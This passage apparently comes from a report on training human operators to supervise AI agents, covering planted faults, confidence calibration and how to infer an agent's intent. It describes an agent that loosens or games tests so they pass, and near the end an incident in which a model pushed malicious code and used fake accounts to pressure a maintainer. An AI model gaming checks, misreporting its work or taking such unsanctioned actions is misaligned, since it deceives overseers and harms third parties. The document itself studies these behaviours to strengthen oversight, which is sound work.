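Whether the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones made no significant difference to the average bid. The one exception, found in an exploratory analysis, was that people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues didn't test whether participants could say where the tool was weak, so a trainer shouldn't assume that operators will work out the pattern in a tool's failures by themselves.

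### Explaining where the failures lie

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a course that explains the pattern in an AI's failures. In the main task, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own, so people could do better only by learning which photos to leave to the AI.

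To find out what to teach, the researchers first had 25 people judge photos both alone and with the AI. A program then arranged the photos in a mathematical space in which similar pictures are close together. It searched this space for regions where a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent many mistakes. The gain from a rule in region N is

G(N) = Σᵢ [ℓ(habit, i) − ℓ(rule, i)]

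where the sum covers the photos in the region and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If people's existing habits led to 60 mistakes in a region and the rule would lead to 35, the gain is 25. The program also limits the size of each region and looks for regions where the same rule suits most of the photos. Because it compares the rule with what people already do, the course doesn't waste time on failures that they already handle well.

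Next, a language model drafts a description of each region from captions of photos inside and outside it. The program then finds the outside photo that fits the draft best and the inside photo that fits it worst, and the model revises the draft to account for both. In one example, the first draft described highways at night in various kinds of weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because captions don't mention the absence of cars. After the program found a busy city street that fitted the draft too well, the model changed the description to a clear, uncongested highway at night.

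In each lesson, the trainee judges a photo from one region with the AI's answer on screen, then learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. She then reads the description and the rule, and sees more photos and how well people and the AI do in that region. At the end, she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

People who took the course got 82.6% of new photos right, compared with 77.2% of those who didn't. Everyone had already read a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and in several categories, such as 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights. The lessons therefore improved on reading about failures alone. It's less clear which part of the lessons helped, because a simpler course with practice and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4%, and its difference from the full course could be due to chance.

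Trained people also chose the AI's answer more often, for 26% of photos instead of 17%. The course made people both rely on the AI more and do better, unlike most of the warnings in the previous section. But Mozannar and colleagues report only overall accuracy and how often people used the AI, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from accepting more good answers and how much from rejecting more bad ones.

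The course didn't help on a second task, multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5. People scored about 75% whether or not they had taken the course. GPT-3.5 was much better at these questions than people working without its advice (73% compared with 53%), and its explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already use these statements to decide when to look harder. Similar lessons might add little if an agent reliably flagged its own doubtful cases.

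A software company could try something similar with its records of which fixes engineers accepted and which of those later proved faulty. It would also need to know how the rejected fixes would have turned out, which few companies are likely to record.

### Could a less reliable agent be a better teacher?

If meeting failures makes people check, an agent that never fails during training might teach them less. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, develops this idea for people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. They see an AI assistant's verdict, give their own and then read a correct explanation. The theory describes how reliable a person thinks the assistant is as

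r = (κr₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where r₀ is the reliability she heard about beforehand, κ is how many verdicts that statement is worth to her, n is how many verdicts she has seen and m is how many of them were right. Say she hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of five verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, she will think it is right 96% of the time. If 4 of the 20 are wrong, her estimate stays at 80%. This would explain why a warning fades when nothing goes wrong.

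More controversially, Trattner proposes that people learn to judge evidence mainly through the checks they make, and that they learn as much from a check whatever prompted it. If so, people who trained with a fallible assistant would be better at judging claims alone months later than people who trained with a more reliable one, because they would have made more checks. But the assistant's reliability would make no difference in an exercise that nobody could complete without checking.

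The Berlin experiments support the theory's first step, that meeting failures leads people to check more. Other research supports the claim that people remember more when they work something out than when they are given the answer. The rest of the theory is untested. In Trattner's simulations, which involved no human participants, practice with a fallible assistant improved unaided judgement 90 days later by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and exercises that required a check improved it by 5.8. The direction of these gains follows from the theory's assumptions, and their size depends on the values he chose for its parameters. The theory also does not cover everyday oversight, where nobody supplies a correct explanation after each decision.

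A trainer can still borrow the exercise. In Trattner's version, the question is which of several changes to the evidence would change the right verdict. For the billing agent, the trainer could ask, "Which of these changes to the contract would make this fix wrong?" The engineer can't answer by copying the agent's conclusion, so she has to compare the code with the contract even when the fix is correct.

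### Choosing which faults to plant

One or two failures were enough to change how students in Berlin checked the aid. A training set can therefore include far fewer faults than the 90 or so that a precise test needs. Two faults for each of the agent's functions seems a reasonable start, since the second shows whether the operator is now looking in the right place.

For an agent with three functions, that makes six faults. If the agent is right 95% of the time, six faults would normally be spread over about 120 outputs, which would take 20 hours to review at ten minutes each. Most trainers will have to fit the faults into fewer outputs, and operators may then conclude that the agent fails far more often than it does. To limit this, the trainer could tell operators the real failure rate and finish with a batch where faults are as rare as they are at work. These experiments didn't test that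 combination. But if people weigh what they see against what they hear as Trattner describes, the final batch will matter more than being told the rate.

Operators need to see successes too, and these should resemble the faults. If every fix involving annual plans in the training set is wrong, the engineer may simply learn to reject fixes that involve annual plans. The trainer could use pairs like these:

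| What the agent does | Faulty output | Sound output to pair with it | Where the engineer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | Miscounts the days in a leap year | Counts them correctly, in clumsy code | Last February's invoices |
| Flags doubtful cases | Doesn't mention that annual customers have different terms | Mentions no exceptions, and there are none | The customer contracts |
| Reports on its work | Says every test passes, after loosening one to hide an error | Says every test passes, after correcting one that was out of date | The history of the tests |

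The engineer should get feedback on both kinds of output, and rejecting a sound one should count as a mistake.

The order in which operators see an AI's successes and failures may also matter. He and colleagues advise against starting with the AI's weaknesses. In the group that saw the worst cases first, people's willingness to switch to good advice fell from 43% to 29%, though the differences between the orders weren't statistically significant. Reichenbach and colleagues began the working session with a failure and it helped, but their students had already practised with an aid that worked. Starting with a few successes takes little effort and is consistent with both results.

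The engineer should also be able to find each planted fault with the information she has at work. If the training set includes a fix that is wrong because of a contract she can't open, she can't tell it from a good one and can learn only to trust the agent less.

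## Practice with feedback on the agent's accuracy and one's own

One or two planted failures can change what an operator checks, but they can't teach her how often the agent is right. To learn that, she has to judge many outputs and find out each time whether the agent was correct. An operator who trusts the agent too little will see it succeed more often than she expected, and one who trusts it too much will see it fail more often, so this practice could correct both errors.

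### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence figure with each answer, and the figure is often too high. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to allow for this. In each of 50 trials, the 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as more common and how confident the AI was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether it was.

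Although the task appeared to be about comparing numbers of dots, both colours always had the same number, so participants could improve only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task, but the best rule for accepting its answers differed between versions.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy, first 10 judgements | Accuracy, last 10 judgements |
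|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People judging the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People judging the underconfident AI improved about as much by learning to trust it more. Both groups improved through the same practice, without being told whether they trusted the AI too much or too little.

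Practice also improved discrimination, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trivia training did not. For the standard AI, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, calculated from the group averages. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that someone who had fully learned the pattern could have scored 97%.

The reversed AI was much harder to judge. At first people did worse than chance because they accepted its confident answers. Over the last 20 judgements, 44% of them still scored 60% or lower, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other conditions. An agent whose confidence is always reversed is unlikely, but an engineer might see something similar on one type of task. For instance, the agent might hedge about routine date fixes and sound certain about contracts it has misread.

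### How one mistake changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of the stated confidence, which is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The intercept b is her baseline trust, which raises or lowers her estimate whatever confidence the AI states. The slope w is her sensitivity, or how much more she trusts a high-confidence answer than a low-confidence one. Someone whose estimate always equals the AI's stated confidence has a b of 0 and a w of 1.

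After each answer she compares her estimate with what happened. If g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, her prediction error is δ = g − v, and she adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α_b · δ

new w = w + α_w · δ · log(c / (1 − c))

The two α values are learning rates, which set how far one surprise moves her. They can differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a participant meets the overconfident AI with a b of 0.62, the average starting value, and a typical w of 0.55. The AI's stated confidence is 90%, or 2.20 in log-odds. Her estimate of the chance that it is right is 0.62 + 0.55 × 2.20 = 1.83 in log-odds, or 86%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.86. After an error by this AI, people's average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b therefore falls to 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.86 = 0.22, and her w falls to 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.86 × 2.20 = 0.46. The next time the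 AI's stated confidence is 90%, her estimate will be 77%. When its stated confidence is 50%, her estimate will be about 56%, down from 65% before the error.

After right answers, by contrast, the learning rate for w was 0.55, so participants came to give high confidence much more weight. By the fiftieth judgement, their average b had fallen to −1.9 and their average w had risen to about 2.8. With those values, participants would take a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 13% chance of being right, and 90% to mean about 99%.

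The people who never mastered the reversed AI ended with a w very close to zero. They had stopped using its confidence but hadn't learned to invert it.

The model predicted 75% of participants' judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. It helps a trainer distinguish two problems that can look the same. An engineer who rejects too many good fixes may have a low b, in which case she needs to see how often the agent is right overall, or a low w, in which case she needs to see how often the agent is right when it sounds sure.

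### What the dots left out

Participants had nothing to verify. An engineer can check the code, so she learns about her own checking as well as about the agent.

They also saw about 25 mistakes in roughly nine minutes, while an engineer whose agent is right 95% of the time would have to review about 500 outputs to see that many. The AI's confidence was an excellent clue to whether it was right in every condition, even when that confidence was biased. If an agent always reports that its fix works, the engineer can learn from practice how often to believe the report, but not which reports to believe.

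### Practice without answers

Li and Steyvers gave everyone feedback, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, randomly assigned who received it. Psychology students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had been very sure of.

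Among students who learned the right answer after each question, the AI with a perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who got no feedback, the AI that had always been wrong was no less persuasive. It talked 48% out of their correct answer, compared with 38% for the AI with a perfect record, a difference that could be due to chance.

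But feedback didn't help everyone. The accurate AI misled 67% of the students who knew its record and only 38% of those who didn't. In the terms of Li and Steyvers's model, the students who knew the record had more baseline trust because they had correctly learned that the AI was usually right, but they had no reliable signal to warn them when it was wrong. An engineer who knows only that 95% of her agent's fixes are right is in much the same position.

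*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. That review had found that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two would do alone. Synergy means that the combination does better than either alone. The typical study had one session, 30 judgements and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave feedback on outcomes.

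Average synergy was −0.17 standard deviations without feedback and +0.12 with it. When the AI explained its answers, synergy was clearly negative without feedback (−0.31) and positive with it (+0.30). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues favour the interpretation that people can use explanations well only if they find out which ones accompanied right answers.

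That evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. None of the 10 studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may explain the result, though its direction held when Berger and colleagues allowed for other study characteristics one at a time. Jones and colleagues have since shown that feedback can change whom people believe, but the students in their study never got a reliable explanation to learn from.

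Even with prompt feedback, people may not change their estimate of an AI's accuracy. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 judgements, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

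Rounding could explain some of this. If someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, one more success should raise her estimate only to 82%. A person who thinks in round numbers will leave it at 80%. One failure should lower it to 73%, a change she is more likely to report. Biswas and colleagues did find that more surprising outcomes were more likely to change people's estimates. A trainer can make small changes easier to see by adding up the results every 20 outputs or so.

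### Operators who misjudge themselves

An engineer who rejects a good fix may underestimate the agent or overestimate her own ability to check its work. Showing her the agent's success rate helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people solved six logic problems, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of them, and then gave their final answers. They also guessed how many they had got right. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for those who rated themselves accurately and 65% for those who underrated themselves.

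This doesn't prove that overrating oneself causes under-reliance, because the grouping is partly circular. The researchers classified people by subtracting their actual score from the score they guessed, and rejecting good advice lowers the actual score. Two people who both guess they got four right can end up in different groups just because one turned down two good suggestions.

Half the participants then took a tutorial with four more problems. They saw the right answer to each one and, if they had got it wrong, an explanation of why. Among people who had misjudged their own scores, the average error in their guesses fell from 1.7 problems to 1.1. On the next six problems, people who had overrated themselves accepted more of the good advice, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance. But people who had underrated themselves accepted less of it, and their accuracy fell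 from 73% to 55%.

He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes and began to overrate themselves. Chance could also explain a lot of this. People were in the group that underrated themselves partly because they had scored unusually high, and someone who does unusually well on six problems will usually do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier scores and don't report a comparison with similar people who skipped the tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial made no clear difference to accuracy. A trainer should still be wary of teaching a whole class that they are worse than they think, since some will be better.

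Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) avoided the circularity in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by measuring self-knowledge on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Their 732 participants estimated how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI estimated more accurately than 94% of people working alone.

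Four in five participants were overconfident. AI estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, from about 65%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about a fifth more from the AI. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Less confident people lost more accuracy on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people lost more where it was right.

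Caplin and colleagues didn't train anyone, and they leave open whether training in calibration would produce the same gains. In an experiment reported in *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) brought people's self-confidence closer to their accuracy. This improved some aspects of how people relied on an AI, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance or make people more accurate when they had initially disagreed with the AI.

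### Doubting the agent or overrating the check

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to measure how much each cause contributes to under-reliance. In their first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true and could search the internet. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had copied the AI. They would have done better by copying it when it was confident, but they were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure.

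A second experiment included statements without the AI's estimate, so the researchers could work out how good people's own information was. They compared the weight people gave each source with the weight it should have under probability theory. People gave slightly too little weight to the AI's estimate and far too much to their own findings. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The calculation assumes, among other things, that everyone combines the two sources in the same way.

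Participants remained overconfident even though they learned the truth after every statement. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The feedback showed the truth next to their own estimate and the AI's, but only for one statement at a time, so they had to notice for themselves how often their most certain answers were wrong.

An earlier study that Agarwal and Moehring worked on found the reverse among professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and weren't overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. An engineer reviewing billing code is a professional, but she may have much less experience reviewing an agent's work than writing her own code. Her trainer can't safely assume she fits either pattern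 and will have to look at her record.

### Choosing the feedback

The record should contain her estimates from before and after she reads each fix, and she should make the first before she reads even the agent's summary, if possible. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence an AI states, which can make their calibration worse. What she needs to see then depends on where her estimates go wrong:

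| What her record shows | What to show her |
|---|---|
| She expects too much or too little before opening the files | How often the agent succeeds at each type of task, with the number of cases |
| She ignores or misreads the agent's doubts | How often the fixes it flagged as doubtful were right, and how often the others were |
| She is too sure, or not sure enough, after reading the files | How often her own verdicts were right, especially when she overruled the agent |
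| Her confidence is right on average, but she still misses faults | The evidence she overlooked, explained one fix at a time |

For example, the engineer whose manager told everyone to trust the agent less rejected 26 fixes, of which 16 were good. Telling her that the agent is right 80% of the time might not change her mind, because she could think the fixes she rejected were among the other 20%. She would find it harder to dismiss a tally showing that she was wrong 16 of the 26 times she overruled the agent.

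*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions as a team, recommends showing the AI's successes and failures by subject during the work, which is close to the first row. The last row is the kind of feedback that improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's art lessons. No experiment described here has given operators all four kinds of feedback, so a trainer who does should check that the total number of mistakes falls.

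### When outcomes come late or never

Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback may be rare in everyday use. An annual customer might not notice a wrong refund until the next renewal, when the engineer has forgotten why she approved the fix. If she writes down her estimate and main reason when she decides, she can still learn from the complaint months later.

At work, the engineer is also more likely to learn that she accepted a bad fix than that she rejected a good one. A customer may complain about a bad fix, but if she rejects a good one and writes her own, nobody finds out that the agent was right. The engineer in the example would eventually hear about some of the 10 bad fixes she accepted and none of the 16 good ones she rejected, so she would probably become even stricter. A second engineer can correct this by thoroughly checking a random sample that includes rejected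 fixes. If he checked 10 of her 26 rejections, he would expect to find about 6 good fixes.

Old work provides answers for training more quickly. A company can have its current agent re-fix bugs that were solved last year and whose fixes have since produced months of correct invoices. The engineer judges each new fix and immediately learns whether she was right, while practicing on the agent she will supervise. The trainer must keep the old fixes out of the agent's reach, or the agent will look better than it is.

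Some work, such as a proposal to redesign the whole billing system, never produces an answer to check against. Practice can't calibrate an operator on this work directly, and a colleague's agreement is a poor substitute because the same persuasive summary may have convinced them both. She can at least test the agent on points she already knows. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students got no feedback and felt sure about the early questions. When the AI disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 88% if it was right and 54% if it was wrong, so what they knew gave them some protection. Yet by the fifth question, which they were unsure about, the AI persuaded 89% if it had been wrong four times and 90% if it had been right four times. An operator who catches the agent in a mistake should therefore write it down, since she may not allow for it next time.

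Operators also can't tell from outcomes why an agent was wrong. Students who got feedback on an AI that was always wrong rated accidental error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them.

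## Training operators to judge what an agent intends

When a customer gets the wrong refund, the engineer learns that the agent's fix was faulty, but not whether the agent slipped, misread her request or took a shortcut that it will take again. Her response depends on the cause. She can correct a slip and carry on, or reword a request that the agent misread. But if the agent is trying to pass tests rather than produce correct bills, a clearer request may only lead it to take another shortcut, so she should stop it from editing the tests at all.

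A good outcome can also hide the problem. If the test the agent loosened happened to be out of date, the bills will be right and nobody will complain, even though the agent would also have loosened a test that mattered.

### One loosened test, three explanations

The engineer can tell a slip, a misreading and a pursued goal apart with the kind of rerun described earlier, because each predicts a different pattern:

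| Explanation | Same task again | The request now forbids changing old tests | An honest fix is now just as quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Happens now and then | Happens now and then | Happens now and then |
| Misread request (the agent took "update the tests" to include old ones) | Usually happens | Stops | Usually happens |
| Pursued goal (getting the tests to pass) | Usually happens | Continues, or the agent finds another shortcut | Stops |

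Suppose she runs the task five times when an honest fix is slow and five times when it is quick. The agent loosens a test in four of the slow runs and none of the quick ones. If those four had been spread at random among the ten runs, all of them would have been slow runs only about 1 time in 42, so a slip is an unlikely explanation. A misreading is also unlikely, because it should have affected the quick runs too. She could check this with the clearer request, which would stop the agent from loosening tests if it had misread the task, but not if it was pursuing a goal.

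That is a lot of work to learn one thing about the agent's intent, whereas she learns something about its competence from every output she checks. Ordinary work almost never provides the comparison, because nobody assigns the same bug ten times.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain and predict what a complex system does, none of them right for every problem. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the physical stance as focusing on the causes inside the system, the design stance on what its behaviour is for, and the intentional stance on agency and intention.

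The physical stance works well when the agent stops halfway because the server ran out of memory. It also explains why the same request can produce different fixes, since a language model usually picks each word with some randomness from the most likely ones. In principle, an operator could use this stance to predict everything the agent does, but nobody can work out from the billions of numbers inside a model whether the agent will loosen a test.

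With the design stance, the engineer predicts that the agent will do what its makers built it to do. If the harness drops the oldest messages when a conversation gets long, she can expect the agent to lose an instruction she gave at the start. Her predictions fail where the agent departs from its design, and presumably nobody designed the billing agent to loosen tests.

The intentional stance is most useful when an agent reaches the same outcome by different routes. Suppose the engineer locks the old tests, and the agent then writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. She wouldn't have predicted this from the server's memory or the harness's design, but she might have predicted it by assuming that the agent was trying to get the tests to pass. The stance works poorly for slips, such as a miscounted leap year, because they serve no goal and someone who looks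 for one will probably invent it.

So operators need to be able to switch between stances. A trainer could have them make a prediction from each stance before a rerun and see which comes true, though nobody tested this exercise in the experiments described here.

### What a five-minute video changed

Many introductory courses teach only one stance, that a language model is "only a machine" that predicts the next word. Chen and colleagues tested a similar lesson by randomly assigning 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and shared a narrator and most of their structure. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction, another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them, and the third presented them as companions that show empathy and get to know the user.

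Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned.

The machine and tool videos had no such effect in the opposite direction. Their viewers gave an average rating of about 2.38 (calculated from the other averages), compared with 2.44 among people who watched nothing. But watching any video made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who watched nothing.

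One reason may be that some ratings had little room to fall. The researchers' analysis grouped "having intentions" with capacities such as free will and self-awareness, and their average rating outside the companion group was only 1.62. But cognitive capacities such as reasoning averaged 4.47, which left plenty of room, and the machine video didn't clearly lower that rating either. Perhaps most viewers already thought of language models as machines and learned nothing that changed their minds.

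Trainers therefore have reason not to expect that telling operators "it is only a machine" will do much to cure over-attribution. Operators may leave with the same beliefs and more confidence in them. Viewers of the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70), which is probably not what a manager would want from a lesson meant as a caution.

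Believing that a model has more of a mind also didn't mean trusting it more. Companion viewers trusted language models' outputs least, at 4.31, and tool viewers trusted them most, at 4.77.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a task in which participants answered eight two-option factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and the other half contradicted themselves, for example by stating both that people can dive at a sunken city and that the government has banned diving there.

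The companion video again raised attributions. None of the videos clearly changed how often people gave the same answer as Theta overall, and the rate was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, and with 87% of its consistent answers, compared with 85% across all groups.

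This is the best evidence in favour of the machine lesson, but it's weaker than it looks. Half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so a participant who rejected them all would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. Participants' accuracy was about 45% whether or not Theta contradicted itself. At work, a self-contradictory summary probably is a sign of trouble, so a habit of noticing contradictions would be useful, but the engineer still wouldn't learn from it what the agent was trying to do.

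Using Theta also changed some beliefs. Among companion viewers, those who had already done the questions rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who hadn't. Ratings of the group of capacities that includes intentions did not clearly change. Seeing a system make mistakes seems to have changed what people thought it could do but not what they thought it intended, roughly as one would expect if outcomes carry little information about intent.

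The study can't show which viewers' ratings were most accurate, because there is no agreed correct rating for "having intentions". It also didn't test whether viewers could predict what a model would do next.

### Seeing too much intent, and too little

People may have evolved to err towards seeing intent. Freire and colleagues describe Justin Barrett's theory that the human mind detects agents too readily because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wasted only a little time, while missing a real predator could be fatal.

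People sometimes attribute less intent to an AI than to a person who does the same thing. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges. In one, somebody says she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" About half of the participants believed the replies came from another person, and the rest believed they came from an AI companion. Based on the published counts, participants classed about 15% of these ironic replies as misunderstandings when they believed a person had written them, and about 39% when they believed an AI had.

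The researchers wrote the replies, so no AI meant anything by them, and calling one a misunderstanding wasn't necessarily wrong. Participants classed most of the replies attributed to the AI as irony, but they were much more willing to assume the AI had made an error when they would have assumed a person wrote the same reply on purpose. If an agent loosened a test, an engineer with the same habit could dismiss it as a glitch, though she would have a serious talk with a colleague who did the same.

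Judgements of blame show a different gap. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal of getting money, to increase its influence over society.

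| Average rating of the AI, out of 100 | User chose goal and method | AI chose the method | AI chose goal and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Blame | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Ability to foresee the harm | 52 | 69 | 69 |

Participants clearly cared whether the AI had chosen the method, but they barely distinguished between an AI that used criminal means for its user's harmless goal and one that was seeking power for itself. A court might reasonably treat the two alike, since the victims lost the same money, but an operator needs to distinguish them. Limits on methods might be enough for the AI that was serving its user, while an AI with a goal of its own could bring that goal to any task. Participants may have noticed this difference without thinking that the power-seeking AI deserved more blame, and nobody asked them to predict what either AI would do next.

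People rated the AI as less able to foresee the harm when its user spelled out the plan, even though the AI had, if anything, more warning in that case. They seem to have inferred foresight from the AI's independence rather than from the information it had. An operator who reasons the same way may assume that an agent following instructions couldn't have foreseen the harm.

In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen the method, this description lowered participants' ratings of the user as a cause from 51 to 25. Explaining an agent as a model plus a harness is accurate and often useful, but trainers may want to add that the operator is still responsible for what she assigned. However, the participants were judging characters in a story, and people may think differently about their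 own responsibility.

Avoiding phrases like "the agent decided" looks like a low priority for trainers who want to prevent over-attribution. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had American adults read articles about AI that either used human-like wording or avoided it. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on who is responsible for AI's harms, whether people might lose control of AI or how well safety testing works. A separate group who read articles about AI's dangers had less faith in safety testing and a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The articles' content mattered more than their wording, at least after one sitting. The companion video may have had an effect because it also made claims, about empathy and understanding. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about intentions directly.

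### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

An incident in July 2026 shows that even specialists with full records can find it hard to infer an AI's intent from its words. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was running a cybersecurity test of how well several models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the most severe case Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no harm.

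An agent's action can be uncommon and still serve a goal, so rarity alone doesn't show that it was a glitch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, an operator would see five clean runs in a row about 3 times in 10. But creating fake accounts and then using them to press for the same malicious code involves several steps that make sense only together, and random errors rarely produce such a sequence.

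A better explanation is that the model made an honest mistake about its situation. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and in August UK AISI's researchers weren't yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it didn't intend to attack a real person.

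The model's written reasoning often supported this interpretation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

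So an operator could have gone wrong by trusting either the model's reasoning or its answers to direct questions. She might have concluded from the reasoning that the model would stop once it knew the truth, or from the answers that it wouldn't attack at all.

The researchers tested the honest-mistake explanation by changing the conditions, much as the engineer does when she rewords her request. They told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attacks, this should have made them less common, but UK AISI found that it didn't lower the attack rate.

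That is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it doesn't establish what the model intended. The reruns really were simulations, and the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. That possibility is hardly more reassuring for a supervisor, because an agent that dismisses a true warning as part of a test is as hard to stop with words as one that doesn't care. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure (the model not reliably acting as people intend), even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They found similar results in models from other providers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

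Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or from newer models detecting that they are in a test. Two expert teams couldn't agree on this even with complete logs and the ability to rerun everything, so a course shouldn't promise that an engineer will be able to explain an agent's behavior from a one-page summary. It should teach her to say that she doesn't know yet, and to undo the harm without waiting for an explanation.

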